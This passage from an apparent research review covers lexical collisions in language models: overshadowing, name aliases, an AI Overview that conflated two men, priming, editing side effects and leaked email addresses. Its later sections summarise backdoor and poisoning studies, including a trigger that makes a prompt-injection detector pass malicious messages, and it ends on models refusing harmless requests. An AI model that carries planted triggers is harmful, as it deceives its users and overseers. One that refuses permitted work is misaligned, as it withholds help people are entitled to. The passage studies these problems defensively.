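Overshadowing is a narrower explanation, in which a frequent association suppresses a rarer one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* for cases where a question contains several conditions and some of them suppress the others. In one example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" overshadows "singer".

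A later paper by much of the same team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tries to predict how often this happens. It compares two groups of facts whose prompts share some tokens. With a shared name, the shared tokens would be "Dan Mercer", and the distinct ones would be whatever tells the singer from the plumber. The researchers define three quantities:

- P, relative popularity, is the number of training examples in the common group divided by the number in the rare group.
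- L, relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinct part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinct, so L is 7 / 1 = 7.
- R, the relative hallucination rate, is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common prompt.

If a model gives the singer's birthplace 90% of the time when asked about the singer and 45% of the time when asked about the plumber, R is 0.5.

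Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, which let them set P and L exactly. R rose with the logarithm of each:

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)  and  R(L) = β log(L / L₀)

α, β, P₀ and L₀ are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, going from 2 to 1 to 10 to 1 in popularity adds as much to R as going from 10 to 1 to 50 to 1. The law can hold only over a limited range, since a logarithm keeps growing but a model that has learned the common answer well can't have an R much above 1. The experiments covered ratios up to 100 to 1.

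This predicts that shared names will cause the most trouble when one person is far better documented and only one word in a long prompt distinguishes the other. R also rose with model size, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to larger models compressing what they learn more efficiently. That result may not hold for real names, because a larger model may also have learned more about the plumber from real text, whereas the artificial sequences contained nothing more to learn about the rare group.

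The researchers also built a method to reduce these errors without retraining. It hides parts of the prompt and checks how the next-token probabilities change, to find information the model is underusing. It then boosts the answers that this information supports. The method improved factual accuracy by 27.9% on their own overshadowing test.

The two accounts are compatible. Sun and colleagues treat overshadowing as a case in which one association is much stronger than competing ones. Their method traces an error back to the words that caused it, while the overshadowing law uses the training data to predict how often errors will occur.

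### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

A model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know who that is." In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers investigated what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku gives this kind of answer. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

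When the model acted as an assistant, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default. When a prompt named someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppressed this default and the model answered. When asked which sport Michael Batkin played, an invented name, the default stayed on and the model declined to answer. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

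The same failure can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. It apparently recognized his name well enough to suppress its default of declining to answer, but didn't have the right answer.

This mechanism could make shared names risky. If the features activate on "Michael Jordan" in a question about a dentist of that name, they would suppress "I don't know" even though the model has no information about the dentist. The model might then describe the basketball player or make something up. The experiments didn't test this. Researchers could ask a model about obscure people with famous names, then give the same people unfamiliar names and compare how often it declines to answer.

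### One person with several names

If a name were the only key to stored facts, a model would have to learn each fact separately for every name a person uses. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with a dataset called RedirectQA. They used Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the right article, to ask about the same fact under different names. The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative versions. Pythia-12B, one of 13 models in the study, gave these answers:

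| Question | Usual name | Answer | Other name | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta | DJ (right) | Jack Back | actor (wrong) |
| Sport | José García Castro | baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II | soccer (right) |
| Birthplace | J. M. Coetzee | Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee | Cape Town (right) |
| Occupation | Stan Coveleski | baseball player (right) | Stan Covaleski | actor (wrong) |

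In every model, changing only the name sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Changes in punctuation, capital letters or accents mattered least, while aliases and abbreviations mattered much more. Initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult. Larger models in the same family were usually more consistent.

However, the facts are not tied entirely to one name. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each person or thing appeared in the training data under any name, and how often under the name used in the question. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely one count is related to accuracy when the other is held constant. When questions to Pythia-12B used the usual name, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the total count and −0.009 with the count for that name. When questions used an alternative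 name, the figures were 0.146 and 0.064. Text about David Guetta under his usual name therefore seems to help a little with questions that call him Jack Back, although correlations this small leave most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

The wrong answers in this study may not be lexical collisions. The model answered "actor" for both Jack Back and Stan Covaleski, so that may be its usual guess for a name it doesn't recognize. The study also can't show how often shared names cause errors, because the researchers removed names that could refer to more than one entry in their source data. A useful follow-up would put those names back and check whether each wrong answer is true of someone else with the same name.

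### Names one letter apart

A person's name can also resemble the name of something else. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real human names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Their benchmark, AmBench, tests whether models recognize these as people's names when looking for private information to remove. For example, the surname "Adomite" is one letter away from the mineral "adamite". When one sentence mentioned "traces of Adomite" at a work site and the next referred to "the culprit", popular models classified Adomite as a substance.

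The researchers tested 12 models, which detected 20% to 40% fewer of these names than of common American first names. Even the strongest models missed up to 20% on average. Newer models usually found more of the names but didn't consistently make fewer false identifications.

Similar spelling is probably not the only cause. The comparison names were among the most popular in the United States, so they were much more familiar. The researchers also chose sentences that would suit either a person or a thing, which makes some wrong answers reasonable guesses. A better control would be equally rare names that don't resemble any other word.

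These errors are near misses rather than lexical collisions under the strict definition, because the two full names are spelled differently. The names may share tokens, depending on how the tokenizer splits them. AmBench also tests only how a model classifies a name. A test of whether "Adomite" brings up memorized facts about the mineral would have to ask the model to write about the person.

Such a mistake can expose private information. Pham and colleagues also tested Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarizes conversations while trying to leave out personal details. Text that resembled an instruction, such as a user's request to keep a certain term unchanged, could make Clio four times as likely to miss these names.

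### When the model restores the original name

Sometimes a model replaces the name in a prompt with a more familiar one. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia passages and asked models to summarize, rephrase or answer questions about them. In their opening example, a student's text describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarize the text calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period instead. This is true, but the summary doesn't report what the student wrote.

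The replacements were different names, such as "Bohr" for "Einstein", rather than misspellings. When summarizing, GPT-4o restored the original in 5.35% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so about half as often. Both rates are out of all the replaced details, including those the summary left out, so the rates among the details it mentioned were higher.

The location of the change made a large difference for GPT-4o:

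| Position of the changed detail | Original restored |
|---|---|
| First quarter of the passage | 11.81% |
| Middle half | 2.35% |
| Last quarter | 0.97% |

Li and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to the beginning of a text, or that Wikipedia articles put their most important information there. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the difference, because a summary is more likely to mention important details in any form.

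Telling the models to use only the given text cut the error rate roughly in half for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These errors closely resemble those on the altered riddles, since the rest of the passage still matches memorized text and leads the model to recall the original detail. The familiar wording could cause the errors, or the model could recognize the facts and correct the false ones. Researchers could test which by rewording the whole passage but keeping the same false details.

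### The Ashley MacIsaac case

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia canceled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online that he had been convicted of sexual offenses. The claim was false and came from an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and displays with its search results. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary had combined his biography with that of another man, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador, with the same last name.

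The false association and the canceled concert are well established. Godin reported in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the First Nation publicly apologized and blamed an "AI-assisted search". The Globe and Mail reported that a later search for MacIsaac's name and a town connected to the other man also returned a summary with a false conviction. Google changed the results, and its spokesperson said the company uses such cases to improve its systems, including those where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context".

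Google's legal responsibility was never established. In February 2026, MacIsaac sued the company for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. CKOM reported that he accused Google of defaming him, and alleged that the AI Overview was defectively designed and that Google knew or should have known the overview could return false information. He also alleged that Google had never apologized, although The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) had reported him saying that it had apologized.

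MacIsaac ended the lawsuit by filing a notice of discontinuance on July 29, 2026. Neither side immediately responded to requests for comment (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*). No reason appears to be public, and the discontinuance doesn't show whether his legal claims had merit.

The case is a clear example of two people being confused, but it may not be a lexical collision. AI Overviews draw on web pages, and MacIsaac said that the false content came from online articles about the other man. The error could have arisen in several ways:

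- The search retrieved pages about both men because of the surname, and the model treated them as one person.
- The retrieved pages were all about the musician, and the model added the convictions from its weights.
- The pages and the weights both contributed.

Only the second and third possibilities could involve a lexical collision, because in the first the false details were already in the model's context. The search that included the other man's town is evidence for the first possibility, since a place name would help a search engine find pages about him. To settle the question, Google would need to recover the pages the model received and run the same request without them. If the convictions no longer appeared in the answer, the model needed the pages to produce the error.

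Corrections may not end the association. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reported that by May 2026, AI Overviews about MacIsaac mentioned the earlier errors, and a search about the other man's offenses returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. News coverage of the mistake also repeatedly puts MacIsaac's name beside the false accusation. A model trained on those articles could learn that the accusation was false, but it could also learn a stronger link between the name and the crimes. Context hijacking shows a similar risk within a prompt, where denying a false answer can make a model more likely to give it.

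## How does newly learned text spill into unrelated prompts?

Training a language model on a new text can change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with that text. Researchers can study this effect by choosing the text themselves and comparing the model's answers before and after training on it. If an unusual word from the text then appears in an unrelated answer, they have good reason to trace it to that text. With a finished model, they usually have to guess which training text an odd answer came from.

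### A text about hurricanes and joy

The most detailed study comes from Google DeepMind. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this effect priming, a term from psychology. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, a collection they named Outlandish. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords:

| Theme | Keywords |
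|---|---|
| Colors | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Each keyword has 110 texts, which range from facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. One text makes false claims about hurricanes and ends by linking joy to the color vermilion.

The researchers ran a separate experiment for each text. In each one, they trained a model on batches of eight examples. For 20 to 40 batches in a row, one example was the Outlandish text and the other seven were ordinary instruction-tuning examples or Wikipedia passages. They then gave the model prompts on the same theme as the keyword, such as "The color of polluted water is".

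After training on the hurricane text, the model used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. One reply described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

The priming score measures how much more likely the keyword has become:

S_prime = average over prompts t of [ P_after(k | t) / P_before(k | t) ]

Here, k is the keyword, and P_before and P_after are its probabilities before and after training. Suppose "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 0.1% after one prompt and from 0.01% to 0.02% after another. The ratios are 100 and 2, so the score is their mean, 51. The word is still very unlikely after both prompts, so a high score doesn't prove that the model will write the keyword. The researchers also sampled replies, and the keyword did appear in them more often.

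Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the text and the prompt had different themes, such as a color and countries. The effect therefore depends mostly on something the text and prompt share, which could be either the word "color" or the idea of color. A prompt like "Wet sand usually looks" would help separate the two, because it is about color but doesn't contain the word.

### Surprising keywords cause more priming

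Sun, Aksitov and colleagues tested whether any of eight measurements could predict priming before training, including the text's length, how easy it was to read, and how well the model predicted it overall. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. The text usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models.

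The researchers also found this pattern among the 110 texts for a single keyword. Those texts share the same test prompts and starting probabilities, so the difference must come from the texts, not just from a word that starts out unlikely having more room to rise in the formula.

A plausible explanation is that learning a surprising word requires a larger change to the weights. To memorize a text, the model may have to raise the keyword's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1, and such a large change could affect other prompts. In PaLM-2, priming grew along with memorization during the first five training steps, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. The researchers say the mechanism is still unknown.

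The relationship between surprise and priming was already clear after a model had seen a text only three times, with 20 batches between showings. The relationship was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data, so these results may not apply to irrelevant words within a prompt.

### Two ways to reduce priming

The first remedy is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. One Outlandish text claims that the main color of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first calls the banana "a bright red-orange color" and only then uses the word "vermilion". The researchers call these intermediate descriptions stepping stones. They tested this method on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, four for each keyword.

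The second remedy changes the training rather than the text. After training, the researchers undid the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. They found this by accident, since the usual practice is to keep the largest changes and discard the small ones.

| Remedy | PaLM-2 | Gemma-2b | Llama-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 75% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Undoing the largest changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

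The figures are median reductions in the priming score. With both remedies, the models still memorized the original text.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole reduction in priming from stepping stones. Texts chosen for their extreme scores would probably score somewhat lower in a second run, but simple rewording and adding consequences of the claim both reduced priming less than stepping stones did. The reduction from stepping stones is also the best evidence that surprise causes priming, because the rewritten texts make the same claims but make the keyword less surprising.

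### The number 79

In an earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers trained PaLM-8B on five invented facts. One was that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. The model then used the number 79 when completing sentences about how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have.

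These prompts share a subject with the invented fact, and the number 79 is unrelated in meaning to running speed. To test whether the words alone were responsible, the researchers made two other versions of the text with the same keywords. One was a sensible paragraph stating that mammals arose more than 79 million years ago, and the other scrambled most of the invented fact. Both caused significantly less priming.

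Putting "mammals" and "79" in the same text was therefore not enough to produce the full effect. The model also forgot the sensible and scrambled versions much faster, so they may have caused less priming because the model had learned them less well. The comparison used only three prompts, all about mammals. Without similar prompts about reptiles or cars, it can't show whether the word "mammals" was necessary.

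Even when the model saw the invented facts only 10 times, it could still predict some of their keywords 10,000 training steps later.

### Shared wording and shared meaning

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied wording and meaning separately. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and trained a small Qwen model on the details of 2,000 of them. They then trained it on questions about people left out of the first training, such as which field a person's major belongs to. A comparison model answered the same kinds of questions about people included in the first training.

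Training on unfamiliar people made the model worse at questions about people it already knew. The researchers wrote variants of each question type to find out which ones suffered most:

| Wording, compared with the training questions | Meaning | Shared tokens | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
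| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording had a much larger effect than changing the meaning. Even the small effect of meaning may be due to wording, because the questions with a different meaning also shared fewer tokens with the training questions.

This experiment measured wrong answers but not whether they contained facts about the new people, so the errors may not be lexical collisions. Dang and colleagues found that the training weakened the model's attention to the person's name, so it relied more on the surrounding words. This effect seems to have spread to other questions because their wording was similar. A model that attends less to the name in a question could plausibly be more prone to collisions.

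Similar names matter less than one might expect. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained newer Qwen and Gemma models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, then retested the models on other facts they had previously answered correctly. When the subjects of the two facts had nearly identical names, perhaps Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, 63.5% of the answers became wrong, but about 35% still did when the names had little in common.

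But fewer than 1% of the roughly 139,000 pairs had names that similar, so they account for few of the errors. The number of other facts that led to the same answer was a better predictor, and answers connected to many facts were more likely to change. These results don't contradict those of Dang and colleagues, who compared the wording of whole questions and not just the spelling of names.

### Edited facts that follow a name

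Knowledge editing changes a single fact by adjusting a small part of a model's weights. ROME, a well-known method, treats a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. To change the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, for example, it uses the internal vector at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" as the key. It then changes the layer so that this key returns a value that leads to the answer "New York". The key is tied to the subject, so the new value can also come up when the question is about something other than the tower's location.

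The first tests missed this problem. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME and the CounterFact dataset, checked for side effects by asking about similar subjects. For example, after an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, a test might ask for Montesquieu's native language in a prompt that didn't mention Darrieux.

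Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, added the edited fact to the start of each of these prompts. In their example, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt mentioned the Louvre. The table gives the share of prompts for which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, still assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the newly inserted one.

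| Version of GPT-J | Original prompt | Edited fact added |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| One layer fine-tuned | 79% | 54% |
| Edited with MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Edited with ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model lost 20 points when its prompt contained a false sentence, probably because of contextual entrainment. After the ROME edit, it lost 46 points with the same sentence, so the edit made the model much more sensitive to it. Some of this loss could still come from copying, since the new answer was in the prompt.

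A later test avoids the problem by mentioning only the subject. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked edited models about unrelated properties of the subject. After the Eiffel Tower edit, a model might complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". This is a lexical collision because the name brings up a learned answer to a different question. The figures below are again the share of prompts for which the right answer was more probable than the inserted one.

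| Model | Unedited | Edited with ROME | ROME with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7% | 29.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.8% | 15.1% | 34.9% |

After ROME edits to GPT-J, the inserted answer had an average probability of 48.4%, and the right answer only 3.3%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention heads that attend too strongly to the subject's last token. Penalizing this extra attention during the edit had almost no effect on whether the edit worked, but it only partly fixed the problem, as the table shows.

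*Causal Path Alignment* (2025) calls the pattern a subject-dominant shortcut. Once the model has processed the subject, the rest of the question hardly affects the probability of the inserted answer. In symbols, P(o | s, r) ≈ P(o | s), where s is the subject, r is the property the question asks about, and o is the inserted answer.

It is less clear whether the shortcut depends on the spelling of the name or on the model's concept of the thing named. Researchers could test this by describing the Eiffel Tower without naming it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) offers some evidence that edits link words regardless of what the sentence means. After an edit of the form "XX is not YY", the model still tended to answer "YY".

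Editing deliberately creates a strong link between a subject and an answer, which is partly why its results are unusually clear, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary training. Tests for this problem are still standard. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) introduced EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 edits that includes questions about other properties of the edited subject. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it, with questions such as "When was Microsoft founded?" after an edit to a different fact about the company.

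### Email addresses that surface later

New text can also make a model reveal something it learned earlier. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted real email addresses from the Enron company's archive into Wikipedia text, each exactly once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on this text and saved a copy of the model after every 10% of the training. They then gave each copy 25,000 short prompts drawn at random from web pages to see which addresses it would reveal.

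The model didn't output some addresses soon after training on them, but did after training on other text. The researchers call this assisted memorization. To find the cause, they went back to the copy of the model saved before each address appeared and repeated the next stage of training without any text that overlapped with the names in the address. Only 10 of the 177 addresses still appeared.

Any other change to the training text might also stop an address from appearing. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the text with fresh, randomly chosen text. Four addresses, tested seven times each, appeared in 35.7% of trials on average. Chance could therefore account for many of the 167 disappearances, but probably not for nearly all of them. Removing the same amount of text that had no overlapping names would have been a better control.

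Another result supports the role of shared n-grams. Many addresses contained the same first name, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which of them would surface. About 94% of the addresses it selected did surface, and it identified 87% of all the addresses that surfaced. The most useful predictor was the number of n-grams an address shared with the later training text. Shared themes are an unlikely explanation, since two people named John may have nothing else in common.

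The overlap in this experiment is between two training texts, and the prompts were random, so the results don't show that mentioning one John in a prompt would lead a model to output another John's address. Researchers could test this by giving the same saved models ordinary requests that mention a John, then the same requests with a name that appears in none of the addresses.

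## Is an accidental collision the same thing as a backdoor trigger?

A backdoor trigger can meet every condition for a lexical collision, but someone has created the link between the trigger and the output on purpose. Deliberate links are usually stronger and more selective than accidental ones, and their creators choose what the model will output. It can still be hard to tell whether a link in a finished model is deliberate or accidental.

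### Trigger, payload and error rates

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model answers questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers "Lima". But if the prompt starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user's wrong suggestion. The phrase is the trigger, and the behavior it causes is the payload.

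Two rates describe how well a backdoor works:

- The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the payload.
- The false-activation rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the payload.

A trigger's success rate means little by itself. If a model agreed with wrong suggestions 90% of the time without the trigger, a 95% success rate would show only a weak trigger. The fairest test pairs each prompt with a matched control, an otherwise identical prompt without the trigger.

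We could measure the same two rates for an accidental collision. In the invented bank complaint, they would be how often the model adds a lecture on the conjunction fallacy when the teller is called Linda, and how often it does when she is called Susan.

| | Backdoor | Accidental collision |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Someone altered the training data or the weights | Ordinary training text happened to contain the same wording |
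| Reliability | Often above 90% in small test models | No general rate appears to be known |
| Specificity | The creator wants normal behavior without the trigger | Nothing ties the link to one exact phrase |
| Content | Whatever the creator chose | Whatever accompanied the wording in training |

### How exact must a trigger be?

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small model with an Engram memory, which looks up stored entries by exact runs of tokens. The model had 14.2 million weights and sorted artificial token sequences into five classes. The trigger was six tokens long, and none of those tokens appeared in ordinary inputs.

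This memory used runs of two and three tokens. The full trigger contains nine such runs, and the middle column of the table shows how many remain in each altered version.

| Version of the trigger | Runs that remain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All six tokens | 9 | 96.6% |
| First five tokens | 7 | 79.8% |
| First four tokens | 5 | 11.7% |
| First three tokens | 3 | 6.1% |
| First two tokens | 1 | 1.0% |
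| All six, in reverse order | 0 | 0.1% |
| No trigger | 0 | 0.1% |

Another reordering of the six tokens also worked only about 0.1% of the time, so having the right tokens in the prompt was not enough. Moving the intact trigger to a different position hardly changed the success rate. The success rate fell much faster than the number of matching runs. With five of the nine runs left, the trigger usually had no effect.

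Fogel and colleagues also left the trigger in the prompt but made the model look up the matched control's entries, and success fell to 0.13%. Replacing table entries, as in the proposed test for accidental collisions, can therefore clearly show such a link when one exists.

The experiment also provides some evidence on hash collisions, in which different phrases share a row of the table. The backdoor changed 72 rows, and 42% of 20,000 ordinary inputs retrieved at least one of them. These retrievals must all have been hash collisions, because the trigger's tokens never occurred in ordinary inputs. The model still classified over 99% of ordinary inputs correctly, so retrieving an occasional altered row did little harm. In another version, the researchers let about 39,000 rows change. Every ordinary input then retrieved altered rows, about 300 times on average, and accuracy fell to 89%, though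 the retrievals may not explain the whole drop.

Planted triggers were less predictable in a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They produced the payload in 45% to 67% of test prompts, depending on the trigger and the training and test sets. Without a trigger, the rate was at most 2.5%.

Ordinary transformers often respond to part of a trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that mislabeled a text, such as a film review, when it contained the name "James Bond". Llama 3.2 3B gave the wrong label 87% of the time with the full name, 43% with "James" alone and 41% with "Bond" alone. It also gave the wrong label about 20% of the time with an unrelated name that was not a trigger, so each word alone added only a little over 20 percentage points. "Bond James" was much less effective than the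 correct order, and near matches such as "Jim Bond" were partly effective.

One word can also produce almost the whole effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined a small Qwen model that detects prompt injections. Its trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cited an internet standard and made the model label malicious messages as harmless. The table shows how often other opening phrases had the same effect.

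| Opening phrase | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC numbers, with a section | 96% |
| An RFC number without a section | 90% |
| Another standard, such as ISO, with a section | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The model had linked the payload to "RFC", and the rest of the citation had little effect. The trigger also worked in all capitals and in all lowercase, even though such changes usually alter the tokens. Changing only the capitalization is therefore an unreliable test for a suspected collision, since a link to the word can survive that change.

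Llama 3.2 1B responded mainly to a different part of the same trigger, the ordinary word "per". Phrases that began with it worked 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other phrases. When Lelle tried a trigger made of common English words in the Qwen model, no single word was enough. The wording of a trigger therefore doesn't reveal which part a model will respond to. The same is probably true of accidental collisions, which is another reason to test suspected words both separately and together.

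### Why ordinary words cause more false activations

Longer triggers cause fewer false activations. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) gave 5,000 general requests to each of three models whose triggers were sets of one to five ordinary words. When the trigger was one word, the payload appeared in 0.8% to 1.2% of replies. The rate was 0.2% to 0.3% with two words and 0.1% with four or five.

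Longer triggers cause fewer false activations partly because unrelated words rarely appear together by chance. If two words each appear in one request in 100 and occur independently, only about one request in 10,000 will contain both. Related words such as "bank" and "teller" appear together more often, so adding a related word to a trigger helps less. A longer trigger prevents false activations only if the model responds to the whole trigger and not to part of it. The Llama model that responded to "per" would misfire on any message that began "per our agreement", however long its intended trigger was.

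Ordinary words turn up in many prompts, which gives accidental collisions many chances to happen. But they also appear in many kinds of training text, so their link to any one passage is usually weak. Like a glitch token, a rare string has few competing associations, which makes it easier to tie to a single response.

A weak accidental link could still matter if its word is common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planted trigger causes an unwanted reply 96% of the time it appears, but appears by chance in one prompt out of 10 million. An accidental link causes an unwanted reply 0.1% of the time, but its word appears in one prompt out of 1,000. Over 10 million prompts, the planted trigger would cause about one unwanted reply and the accidental link about 10.

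### How few examples are enough?

A backdoor doesn't need much training text. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made a model output gibberish. The number stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on far more text.

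Fine-tuning can require even fewer poisoned examples. In Lelle's experiments, 25 poisoned examples among 546 ordinary ones were enough for the trigger to work every time in the smaller Qwen model. With 15, it worked 31% of the time, and with 10 or fewer it had almost no effect. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the trigger worked 58% of the time after only five.

"Linda" doesn't necessarily work like a backdoor trigger, even though the Linda puzzle presumably appears in far more than 250 documents. In poisoned data, the trigger almost always appears with the payload and rarely anywhere else. "Linda" also appears in a vast number of texts that have nothing to do with probability, and those texts weaken the link between the name and the puzzle.

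An accidental link should be strongest when a phrase appears almost only alongside one kind of content. The Chinese spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary nearly fit this description. The text they came from may have resembled poisoned data, even though the spammers were probably trying to influence search engines.

### "Natural backdoors"

Some researchers use the term "natural backdoor" for a trigger-like pattern in a model that nobody has tampered with. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, reported 315 natural backdoors in 56 models, with at least one in every model. Most of the models classified images. In one that classified film reviews, inserting "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of test reviews. The association plausibly comes from the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, but the example doesn't establish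 this.

Tao and colleagues argued that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both in the same way. Later work on programming models supports a weaker claim. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched six models for variable or function names that would change the output. When three of the models judged whether code contained a defect, natural triggers worked between 3% and 74% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. When StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder wrote short summaries of code, natural triggers worked only 3% to 10% of the time.

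In one example, StarCoder correctly summarized a function as closing something. After Chen and colleagues renamed "id" to "jupyter_eid" in the code, StarCoder summarized the function as opening a project. A programmer could make such a change without intending to mislead the model.

The researchers trace natural backdoors to spurious correlations, patterns that happen to accompany an answer in the training data but aren't the reason for it. They found that biased data could be one cause and that training settings made little difference. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a review of a US intelligence research program on backdoors. Their example is a model that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds.

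A natural backdoor therefore seems to be a spurious correlation strong enough for one fixed pattern to change the output on many inputs, rather than a separate kind of thing. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger cannot be told apart from an ordinary feature. For example, a tennis ball can work as a trigger in models trained on ImageNet, an image collection, even though nobody planted it.

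Some of these triggers may not reflect correlations. Researchers find many of them with programs that search for whatever words change the output most. One of the triggers for judging code was "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", and Chen and colleagues found that "Choice" never appeared in the data used to train the model for that task. The model could have learned the association in earlier training, or the search could have found an input that happens to confuse it.

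Most natural backdoors also aren't lexical collisions. A model that misjudges a film review still outputs one of the labels it was asked for, so it produces no off-task content. The "tomatoes" result is relevant, though, because it shows that one irrelevant word can outweigh the rest of a text even if nobody planted it as a trigger.

There is little evidence about natural backdoors in large language models. The TrojAI report has a section on them but says that very few studies exist. The experiments in that section examine attention in models with planted triggers.

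### Refusals set off by harmless words

If a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program, it seems to have reacted to the word rather than the request. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, tests for this with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama 2, one of the models tested early on, refused many of the prompts, but those early results are now mainly of historical interest.

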